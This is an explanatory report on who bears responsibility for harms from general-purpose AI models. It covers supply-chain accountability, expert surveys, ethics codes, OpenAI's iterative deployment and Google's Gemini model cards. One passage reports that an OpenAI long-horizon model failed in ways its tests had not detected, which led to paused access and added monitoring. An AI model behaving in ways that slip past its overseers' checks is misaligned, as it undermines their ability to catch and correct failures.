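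Foreseeing a harmful use is not enough to make a toolmaker responsible for it. Hammer manufacturers can foresee burglaries, but they are excused because they can do very little to prevent them. A model developer can usually do more. Howard is right that no developer can guarantee that a model will never do harm, but developers can still take precautions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* claims only that no single method will block harmful uses in every context, and it allows that people can constrain a system in various ways.

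An AI engineer interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) worked on a team that supplied tools for face detection, which determines whether a picture contains a face. The team removed parts that would have made it too easy to build facial recognition, which identifies whose face it is. The engineer acknowledged that anyone could still train a recognition model themselves, but it would take more work.

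### A hosted chatbot and an open-weight image model

These arguments lead to four questions about a particular model. The answers differ a good deal between a chatbot that the developer runs on its own servers and an image generator that anyone can download.

| Question | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight image model |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer have expected this kind of use? | Usually, once the service has run for a while, because the developer can study what people do with it. | Often, from what people did with earlier image models, but it cannot watch its own users. |
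| Can the developer act after release? | Yes. It can filter requests and answers, change the model or close an account. | Hardly. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one. |
| Can it make harmful uses harder without losing the useful ones? | To some extent, and it can adjust a filter that blocks too much. | To some extent before release, for example by leaving some pictures out of the training data, but others can retrain the model. |
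| Is someone else better placed to prevent the harm? | Often not, if the developer sells directly to the public. | Perhaps a company that builds an app with the model. If people run it at home, only they can. |

The comparison with a hammer fits the chatbot poorly because a manufacturer gives up control of a hammer when it sells it, whereas a company that hosts a chatbot takes part in every use. The company may not be able to read millions of conversations, but it can look for patterns in them. Widder and Nafus mention proposals to detect misuse of AI services by analysing their logs automatically.

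The image model is much more like a hammer, since its developer cannot intervene once people have downloaded it. But the developer chose to release it that way. If the developer knows that people used earlier models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and that it will be unable to stop this from happening again, it has to take whatever care it can before the release. Matthias conceded something similar about selling his elevator.

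Whether the release is careless depends partly on what else the model is good for and how much it adds to what people could already do. If similar models are already available, one more may make little difference, although Thompson would not accept this as an excuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that policymakers deciding who has to deal with the harms should consider how developers release their systems.

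### Models as targets for regulation

Some people who do not want to excuse developers also support Howard's preference for regulating applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications or screening tenants. The single-task systems all help someone make a decision, so they raise similar worries about fairness and transparency, and one law can cover many of them.

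A general-purpose model can screen tenants, write children's stories, draft legal documents or write computer code, and the risks differ with each use. A story may contain unsuitable content, a legal document may include invented facts or expose a client's secrets, and code may have security holes. A rule about the model itself has to leave out the details that make each use risky. Regulators then fall back on technical properties, such as the amount of computing power used in training. These are easy to measure but are weak indicators of harm, so the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

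Wang and colleagues think testing has the same weakness. Someone who tests a loan-scoring system knows what it is supposed to predict and what kind of information it will receive, and can compare its predictions with known outcomes. Other testers can repeat the exercise. With a general-purpose model, testers have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may reveal little about how well it does a particular job, and companies can later change its behaviour by adapting it. They criticise a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that such an assessment can miss causes of harm, because harm also depends on the users and organisations around the model.

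Companies can also avoid a rule about a technology by changing the technology. When European Union legislation targeted crops altered by one method of genetic engineering, seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues would therefore use technical criteria only as a last resort. They set three conditions:

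- Rules about uses are demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

On liability, they give the defence considerable support. The developer of a tool for one task often works with the customer and knows the final use, but many uses of a general-purpose model are "hard, if not impossible, to foresee". The law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm. They note that telephone makers are not held liable for crimes organised over the phone.

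However, Wang and colleagues also list hiring, lending, housing, legal drafting and programming as uses of such models. If researchers can write that list, so can a developer. The developer cannot foresee that a particular law firm will file a document with an invented quotation in it, but, as with Thompson's oil executive, ignorance of the particular case does not seem to be much of an excuse.

Dividing responsibility along the chain may be harder still. Under American product liability law, a component supplier is liable only under certain conditions, such as when the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. This works for a car with faulty brakes, because an investigator can examine the brakes separately. But when a company adapts a model by training it further, the result cannot be neatly separated into the original and the addition.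 Courts would have to work out what the company changed and whether the change led to the harm, which would make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless say none of this exempts the developers of general-purpose models from responsibility for harm further down the chain. Developers keep access to the core of the system and can control what they release. They are few, and everyone else depends on them for models and computing power. The point about control applies better to a hosted chatbot than to a model that people have already downloaded.

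This is where their analysis parts from Grimmelmann and Widder's. Wang and colleagues mainly ask what regulators should aim at, and for them generality is a real obstacle. Grimmelmann and Widder ask whether a provider may disavow a responsibility that it would ordinarily have, and they doubt that generality is enough. Both could be right. A law might regulate hospitals' use of chatbots without regulating chatbots, and a developer that ignored a known fault could still be to blame for what happened in a hospital. Howard's statement runs these two questions together when it moves from the difficulty of preventing every harmful use to the conclusion that the law should leave model development alone. (European Union law regulates both models and uses.)

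Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, point out that companies offering AI tools can resolve or avoid many legal questions through the terms that customers accept online. A developer could state in those terms that the customer is responsible for every use, whether or not the argument for this is sound. The terms offer less protection against claims by a patient or tenant who never agreed to them, and a misuse defence against such people remains unproven in court.

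### Engineers who think it is someone else's job

Some of the people who build AI systems also believe that responsibility lies with someone else. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build these systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. All but one were men. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the interviews, most of which lasted about an hour.

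Software engineers usually divide a large program into modules, so each person can work on one part and use the others without knowing how they work. Widder and Nafus found that many of their participants thought about ethics in the same way. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought somebody working on another part of the system should deal with it.

Those furthest from the final use tended to say their work was too general to be harmful in itself. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. He said he did not know how he could stop the harm, because "I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built a translation demo from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework, and thought the client who eventually deployed the service had final responsibility for biased translations.

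Developers who worked closer to the use of their software did not always take more responsibility for it. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". In a later talk, Widder described responsibility in such supply chains as "always elsewhere, and thus nowhere".

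Widder and Nafus cite a 2020 interview study by Will Orr and Jenny Davis as evidence that engineers do not consider aspects of business relationships part of their own work if those aspects are hard to separate into modules.

Participants also gave practical reasons. One said nobody had given him any time to think about responsible AI. Several described ethics paperwork as a low-status job, and one team had a contractor write its first model card, the document meant to tell others about a model's uses and limits. A user-experience researcher knew his current clients and did not think they were doing harm, but he doubted that anyone could keep track of them if their number grew to 10,000.

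The participants did care how their software was used, though. One wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose. Another worked for a company that had cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using his team's software unethically. The one woman in the study watched a potential client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client lost interest.

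It is hard to know how common these attitudes are, because the sample is small and Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts. They also published the study in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and were mainly interested in engineers who work at a distance from the final customer. An engineer at a company that trains, hosts and sells its own chatbot has fewer people to hold responsible, apart from the user.

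Engineers may also be wrong to picture the industry as a set of separate parts. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues say in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack modularity. A possible reason is Wang and colleagues' point that adapting a model for a new use changes the product itself. If the parts are not really separate, engineers cannot attach a separate set of duties to each one.

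Widder and Nafus suggest several responses. Companies could keep the modules, but each could add what it knows to a model card as the model passes along the supply chain. Customers could question their suppliers about how they built a model, as buyers of physical goods often do, and write duties into contracts. The most radical proposal is to stop building for everyone and build each system slowly with the people who will use it, which would in effect do away with general-purpose tools and their makers' defence.

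### Experts who think it is the developer's job

A much larger group gave a different answer in late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, including false information, fraud, cyberattacks and overreliance on AI, and each expert rated those in their own area of expertise.

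Respondents rated how responsible seven kinds of organisation or person were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median.

The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, with a consensus on most of them. They also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and users at most a moderate rating, although the experts judged these two groups the most vulnerable. The experts agreed more about who was primarily responsible than about who was moderately responsible. One participant compared AI developers to social media companies and called them "the best point of intervention".

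These results count against the general-purpose defence, but less than they appear to. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer could score highly for having the skills to reduce a risk, even if it is not to blame for the harm and should not have to pay for it. The survey covered forward-looking responsibility, while the defence is largely about who answers for harm afterwards. The test for consensus was also fairly generous, since with a median of 4 it allowed answers anywhere from "moderately" to "primarily" responsible.

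The choice of experts also matters, because people who study AI risks for a living may expect more of developers than engineers do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary, mentions risk and governance staff at large companies, AI safety specialists at government institutes, academics and policymakers among the experts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

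Saeri and colleagues think that developers must act to prevent the most severe harms, because deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale. That is plausible for a cyberattack that a model makes possible, but less obviously true of the clinic, which could have checked its chatbot's summaries before anyone relied on them. The researchers also doubt that developers will do enough voluntarily, since a company that slows down to take precautions bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit.

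The engineers and the experts do not necessarily contradict each other. An engineer who says that preventing misuse is not part of the job may be describing the job accurately. The experts were rating the organisations that develop AI, and an organisation can make preventing misuse someone's job.

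## Proposed rules for acting before the uses are known

A company can make preventing misuse someone's job, but that person still has to decide when to act. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time its effects are clear, society may depend on it so much that the harms are hard to undo. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, takes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge.

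Before releasing a chatbot, for example, a developer can retrain the model or remove a feature without affecting customers. Two years later, the developer may know that clinics use the chatbot to shorten patients' notes, but by then the clinics have arranged their work around it.

One response is to get better at predicting effects. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain and people tend to focus on dramatic possibilities. In nanotechnology, for example, Eric Drexler's scenario of tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet drew attention away from more likely problems, as Drexler later acknowledged. The other response is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct mistakes. This idea draws heavily on the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society before extending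 them.

### The Rules of 2010

In March 2010, a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began to write a short statement about responsibility for computer systems, according to Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*. Its signatories call it "The Rules". A later article with the same main title, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), gives the text of version 27, which has five rules:

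1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with each other and with people who knowingly use it.
2. A person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved. Each person must answer for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
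4. People can build or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of its surroundings, including the laws, customs and infrastructure it depends on.
5. People who build, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

The second rule, under which shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", is the most important for general-purpose models. It directly addresses the problem of many hands. By this rule, the engineer who compared his work to making pipes could not reduce his own responsibility by pointing to his customer. Kiener reaches a similar view about who must answer to victims.

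Compensation, however, is a fixed sum. If a court awards a patient £100,000, the more the developer pays, the less the clinic has to pay. The Rules give no method for dividing such a sum, so they leave liability undecided.

The rules also leave open how hard a developer has to look for possible effects. Responsibility depends on what a particular person could reasonably foresee, which might seem to reward people who avoid finding out. The fourth rule partly prevents this by requiring a reasonable effort, but it is unclear how much effort is reasonable for a model that could be used in thousands of settings.

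Quantum computing is a useful test because Grodzinsky and colleagues wrote about it before anyone had built a large quantum computer. They expected such machines to let people read messages protected by the most common forms of encryption. They argue that under the Rules, the developers are morally responsible for this and its effects on society. The developers are responsible even if they do not know whose messages someone will read. Thompson likewise did not excuse the oil executive for not knowing which crew would skip a procedure.

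Grodzinsky and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to use an artifact for an unintended purpose first ask its creator whether this would be responsible. A hospital could ask the maker of a specialised machine. The advice is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because few purposes are clearly unintended and a developer with millions of customers could not advise each of them.

By 2012, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed the Rules. Ordinary computer users could sign as well as professionals. The Rules have no organisation behind them, so nobody can discipline a signatory who breaks them.

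### The ACM Code of Ethics

Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, who wrote the 2012 article with others, also helped write the current ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Donald Gotterbarn, who told the story of the X-ray device that crushed a patient, chaired the task force that wrote it. Unlike the Rules, the ACM code (2018) has provisions for risks that nobody can foresee.

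Under one provision, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, computing professionals should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This rule is practical for a developer that does not know its model's uses, because it does not require a list of them. Under another provision, on security, if misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Applied strictly, this would rule out almost every general-purpose model, because some misuse is always predictable, but the word "may" leaves the decision to the professional's judgement.

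The Code also gives extra duties to the leaders of organisations whose systems become part of society's infrastructure. They should continually monitor how society uses the system, because their obligations are likely to change as more people adopt it. Where suitable standards of care do not exist, professionals have a duty to make sure that someone develops them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubted whether anyone could set such standards for AI, and the Code does not settle that question.

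ACM members must follow the Code, and the ACM can discipline those who break it. But the ACM has no such power over engineers who aren't members or companies that build models, so the Code binds far fewer developers than a law would. The Code also does not specify how often to reassess a system or who in a company can refuse to release it. An engineer whose managers ignore a serious risk may have to become a whistleblower.

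### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental when it came out, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can be familiar in some ways and experimental in others. People have run nuclear power stations for decades, but they have hardly any experience of storing nuclear waste for 10,000 years.

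Van de Poel argues that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one, so people should conduct it deliberately and responsibly. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had already proposed that engineering follow medical research in asking each participant for informed consent, but van de Poel sees three problems with this. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. If each of them has to consent, any one of them can block something that would benefit everyone else. And the information they would need may not exist yet.

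He therefore went back to the general principles behind medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. He examined how three codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code, apply these principles, and adapted the results to technology. This produced 16 conditions, which fall into six groups here.

| Group | What the conditions demand |
|---|---|
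| Containment | Learn what you can by other reasonable means first, such as laboratory tests. Contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. Do not undermine society's ability to cope with surprises. |
| Small steps | Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. Keep the set-up flexible, so that society does not become locked in to the technology. |
| Monitoring | Watch the data and the risks while protecting privacy. Make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment. |
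| Consent | Inform the people involved. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it. |
| Ability to stop | Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. Make sure that any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it. |
| Benefit and fairness | Have good reason to expect social benefits. Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit. Distribute hazards and benefits fairly. |

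Two of these conditions are deliberately looser than their medical equivalents. Medical researchers have to show that the benefits of a study outweigh its risks. Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can weigh unknown risks. He also replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body. A majority might then sacrifice a few people for the common good, so he adds rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, protection for vulnerable people, and compensation.

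The conditions do not require anyone to know a technology's uses in advance, so they suit general-purpose models better than a hazard analysis like the one for the infusion pump. But they assume that somebody is in control. Kroes's *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that if introducing a technology is a genuine experiment, it should be possible in principle to stop it. According to the *Editors' Overview* of the journal issue in which both papers appeared, Kroes argues that control loses its usual scientific meaning when researchers study a system of people and technology. An open-weight model is an extreme case because nobody can recall it after its release.

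Other academics have also used the framework. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, for instance, applies it to AI at work. The condition about withdrawal is hard to meet for employees, since leaving the experiment could mean leaving their jobs. The framework does not specify who should check that a developer meets the conditions. One condition requires a clear distribution of responsibilities, but the developer, its customers and the government still have to agree on who is responsible for what.

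### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment resembles van de Poel's proposal. The company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, partly to learn from their use. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it wants to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI.

OpenAI presents this as a change of approach. When it developed GPT-2, an early language model, it thought human-like AI might arrive suddenly, so it treated the systems of the time with more caution than their apparent power warranted. It initially withheld GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses. It now expects progress to be continuous and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

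Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes this history. He argued that the release of GPT-2 was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because the company released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a company can be cautious and still learn from use. The staged release was also closer to van de Poel's idea of scaling up deliberately than a full public launch would have been.

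OpenAI's practice meets some of the conditions well. One can reasonably expect its models to bring social benefits, and the company can monitor the products it hosts. It has also stopped an experiment when something went wrong. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it describes giving a limited number of its staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests, improved the training and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

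OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode supports the claim that some failures appear only in use. But the company found these failures during a small internal trial, which someone who wanted more containment would also have recommended. Pausing a model that a few employees use is also much easier than withdrawing one that thousands of businesses depend on.

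The condition about small steps is only partly met. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but Popper also wanted to limit how much of society took part, and OpenAI can release a model to an enormous number of people at once. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, which at that scale would be about 630,000 people. The estimate shows that the company monitors its users' condition, and also how many vulnerable people are taking part. Van de Poel would exclude such people, give them more protection or make sure they benefited.

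Containment is partial too. OpenAI tests models before release, and *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company as saying that it might restrict a model to controlled environments or trusted users if risks became unacceptable. OpenAI thus treats wide release as normal unless there is a special reason for restriction, whereas van de Poel would have a developer start small and justify each expansion.

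OpenAI wants to give society time to adapt, but adapting may make it harder to meet van de Poel's condition that developers avoid lock-in. A clinic that has adapted to a chatbot has retrained its staff and perhaps stopped hiring people to write summaries. It copes better with the chatbot but would find it harder to give up. This is the later stage of the Collingridge dilemma, and it is why van de Poel sets the condition.

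OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment does least to secure consent. A ChatGPT user can withdraw by closing an account, but a patient may not know that their clinic uses the model. Users have some influence because OpenAI learns from what they do, but the company makes the decisions. None of its three reasons for iterative deployment would require a democratic body to approve a release, or the company to compensate people who are hurt while it learns.

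KORA, a child-safety benchmark that Hilbert cites, also offers some evidence about how reliably developers learn. It includes a score for how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 90%. GPT-5.4, released three months later, scored 77%. This is only one category of one benchmark, but it suggests that a developer can lose some of what it has learned when it releases the next model.

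### Responsibility graded by intention

Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, criticises companies for treating the public as unpaid testers even though someone "suffers from the harm done". Because competition pushes developers to release early, he wants them to move resources from preventing harm before release to a strong duty of care afterwards, with quick and adequate compensation.

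This is part of a broader proposal for dividing responsibility. Matthias thought that learning machines could break the connection between people's decisions and a machine's behaviour. Hilbert thinks that no existing system has done so, because people make deliberate choices at five stages: setting the training goal, training the model, deploying it, using it, and watching for harm afterwards. Under the proposal, the more specifically a party intended an output, the more responsible it is, and what it knew or should have known also counts.

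He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses to give it six sides but does not choose which number comes up. If rolling the same number five times in a row caused damage, the manufacturer would know that this was unlikely but possible. A clear warning might then shift responsibility to the person who kept rolling. Similarly, a developer does not choose each sentence its model writes, but it does choose the training that makes some kinds of sentence more likely than others.

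Grading responsibility by intention has an awkward result for general-purpose models. A company that trains a model for no particular task has a much less specific intention than one that builds a tool for diagnosing lung cancer, so it would seem to bear less responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. A developer could reduce its share by being vague about what its model is for. Hilbert limits this by holding developers responsible for categories of harm that were foreseeable risks of their design. But someone then has to decide how broad a category is, a difficulty Kiener's account also faces.

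It is also unclear who owes the duty of care after release. Hilbert criticizes the companies that release models, but his table of the five stages assigns the post-release stage to users, consumers and operators. He lists four problems that existing law does not fully cover: harms that appear only after deployment, dividing responsibility among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, and providing remedies quickly enough.

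One of his suggestions for harm with many contributors is a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the patient in the clinic case without first determining who was to blame. But if the patient had died, payment would be a poor substitute for prevention, and van de Poel accepts compensation only where harm cannot be reversed.

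Hilbert claims that four recent American cases point in the same direction as his scheme by different legal routes, but not that any court has adopted it. He has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a disinterested observer of those courts.

### Responsibility divided by phase

An earlier proposal also divides the work by stage but is more specific about tasks. In October 2023, AI Singapore, a research programme, held a roundtable for people from industry, government and universities. *Responsibility For AI* (Norhashim, 2023) summarises the discussion and ends with a table of who should do what during research, development, deployment and use.

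During research, regulators create supervised test environments where developers can look for fundamental risks. During development, developers follow standards for handling data and disclose what their models can and cannot do. During deployment, deployers test the model against the rules of their own industry and manage its risks there. Once the product is in use, deployers teach users about their responsibilities as users, and users follow the guidance. In the clinic case, the developer would disclose the risk of omissions and the clinic would check for them.

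The scheme is sensible as a list of tasks, but it leaves the hardest decisions to others. Developers and deployers are supposed to find the gaps between their responsibilities and close them by contract, and regulators are supposed to define how everyone shares responsibility for users' safety. The participants recognised that a small customer may have to accept whatever contract a developer offers. They also asked whether developers should have to keep monitoring how people use their systems, the question on which iterative deployment depends most, but Norhashim does not report an answer.

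Some models also do not fit neatly into separate phases. A company that hosts a chatbot may still be developing it while people use it, so it has the duties of several phases at once. Norhashim acknowledges that one organisation can have several roles. His report is a record of one discussion, funded by a grant from Google's charitable arm, and did not commit the participants to anything.

### Responsibility shared by everyone involved

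*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) starts from injustice instead of the stages of a product's life. Buddeberg draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothing made in sweatshops. Young thought focusing on liability excused too many people, who could say they had not known, were working for somebody else, or were powerless in a competitive market. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed gave similar reasons.

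Young proposed that everyone who takes part in an unjust system, or benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. Their duties depend on their position and their power to act. A clothing company has to do more than a customer, and even the exploited workers have some responsibility, partly because they know most about the problem. Buddeberg applies this to AI, including to the poorly paid people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data.

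Buddeberg adds an idea from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. This idea suits technologies with unknown uses because the duty to look for problems exists before anyone knows what those problems are. She notes that some risks of AI may still be unknown and some of its applications are only just emerging, so people need to keep examining the rules as well as the technology.

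On this view, a developer that does not know how clinics use its model should help find out, and a clinic that discovers a problem should tell the developer and other clinics. What the patient should do is less clear, since a person who has never heard of the model can hardly help change it.

The proposal does not set out how much each party must do or what should happen if a party does nothing. Buddeberg also supports legal liability and regulation, but her shared responsibility has no fixed authority, and anyone affected by a system can demand reasons from the people behind it. She cites the European Union's AI Office as one institution that can take on part of this work, but expects much of the pressure on companies to come from workers and the public.

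## What Google's Gemini model cards say about intended use

Norhashim's roundtable wanted developers to disclose what their models can and cannot do, and Buddeberg wants everyone in the supply chain to pass on what they learn. Developers usually share this information in a model card, a short document they publish with the model. Google is a good company to examine because its researchers helped invent the format and it now publishes cards for dozens of models.

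### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) recommended that developers publish one or two pages of information with each model they release. Eight of its nine authors had Google email addresses.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting," the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, raised the concern that people were using models in medicine, hiring, education and policing with very little information about where the models worked. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women, than on others. Researchers discovered these faults only after companies had put the systems into use.

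The proposed card has nine sections, according to the summary in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The section on intended use has three entries:

- **Primary intended uses:** the tasks the developer had in mind, whether general or specific.
- **Primary intended users:** for example, hobbyists or businesses.
- **Out-of-scope uses:** things that people might easily try to do with the model but that it does not suit.

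Mitchell and colleagues based the third entry on warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". (A token is a word or part of a word.) In another, they refer people with colour photographs to a different model.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes cards for two real models, one of which detects smiles in photographs. Its card lists intended uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people, and finding pictures of people smiling. It also lists the model as unsuitable for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged how faces looked rather than what the people in them felt.

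The warning is for honest customers with a legitimate reason to detect emotions, such as a shop that wants to know whether its visitors are happy and would otherwise rely on a tool unsuited to the task.

The intended use also affects how a developer tests its model. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and thought developers needed to consider the intended use when choosing those groups. A smile detector for a children's app, for instance, needs testing on children's faces. The maker of an infusion pump likewise states the use first and then tests for it.

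But the proposal accommodated general models by letting developers define the uses "as broadly or narrowly" as they intended. The card also only had to cover uses they had envisioned during development, not those that customers discovered later. A developer can therefore follow the proposal fully and still tell readers very little.

### The Gemini 3 cards

Gemini is Google's main family of general-purpose models. In its report on the first version, Google expected the model's abilities to "enable a wide variety of use cases".

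At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The following spring it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (Fortune, 2025). Google published one some weeks later, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

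Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in the same month as the model. In the introduction, Google DeepMind promises more information than in earlier cards, including about intended uses. Google then published cards for *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), a faster and cheaper model, and for *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. It later added cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

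| Model | Date of card | What Google says the model suits | Where readers can find the acceptable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | November 2025 | Applications that need agentic performance, advanced coding, long or mixed-media input, or algorithm development | Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy |
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | Users and developers, for agentic workflows, everyday coding, reasoning and planning, and mixed-media analysis | 3 Pro card |
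| 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | The same applications as 3 Pro | 3 Pro card |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | "Users, developers, and enterprises", for agentic workflows, coding and business processes that last several weeks | 3 Flash card |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | The same as 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash card |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | The same three groups, for agentic workflows, complex video reasoning, coding and business workflows | 3.6 Flash card |
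| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | The same three groups, for software engineering, agent tasks and complex knowledge workflows | 3.7 Flash card |

("Agentic" means that the model carries out a task over many steps, usually with the help of other software.)

Most of these entries describe what the model is good at. They appear under the heading "Benefit and Intended Usage", and much of the text could be used in an advertisement. Companies in almost any industry might want coding or "complex knowledge workflows", and almost any customer could be described as a user, a developer or an enterprise.

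A clinic that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash and wants to know which uses are acceptable has to go through six cards, from 3.8 Flash back to 3 Pro, to find the name of the policy. The 3.8 Flash card's entry on acceptable use also refers to the wrong model, "Gemini 3.7 Flash". This is probably a copying error, but it suggests that nobody checked the entry carefully.

Everyone who follows the chain of references arrives at the same policy, so the chain does not change the rules, but it does make the policy harder to find. Google could name the policy in every card, as it does in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a model that makes videos.

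Google has treated some models' limitations in the same way, which is more of a problem because a new model may have new faults, even if the rules for its use can stay the same. The 3.5 Flash card refers readers to the 3 Flash card for known limitations, and that card refers them to the one for 3 Pro. According to the 3 Pro card, the model may hallucinate (invent facts), is occasionally slow, and has knowledge only up to January 2025. Google wrote this about a model it had released six months before 3.5 Flash.

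The later cards for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash improve on this by listing limitations of their own. They also warn that the models' knowledge extends to March 2026 in some subjects but may stop at January 2025 in others. A clinic could use that warning, because advice about medicines changes.

### Unsuitable uses and forbidden uses

At the end of the chain, Google DeepMind lists four kinds of system that should not include Gemini 3 Pro:

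- Systems that engage in dangerous or illegal activities.
- Systems that compromise the security of Google's or other people's services.
- Systems that engage in sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities.
- Systems that misinform or mislead people.

Nothing on Google's list obviously covers a clinic that uses the model to shorten patients' notes. The list is mainly for people who already know they intend harm, while the clinic needs to know whether the model is reliable enough for the job. An out-of-scope entry like the one on the smile detector's card would help to answer that.

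This part of the card used to describe what a model is unsuitable for, and now describes what Google forbids. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) combines the two. It keeps the three original entries but includes "potential misuse cases" among the out-of-scope uses. This is reasonable if developers cover both unsuitable uses and misuse, but a developer that lists only misuse can appear to have completed the entry.

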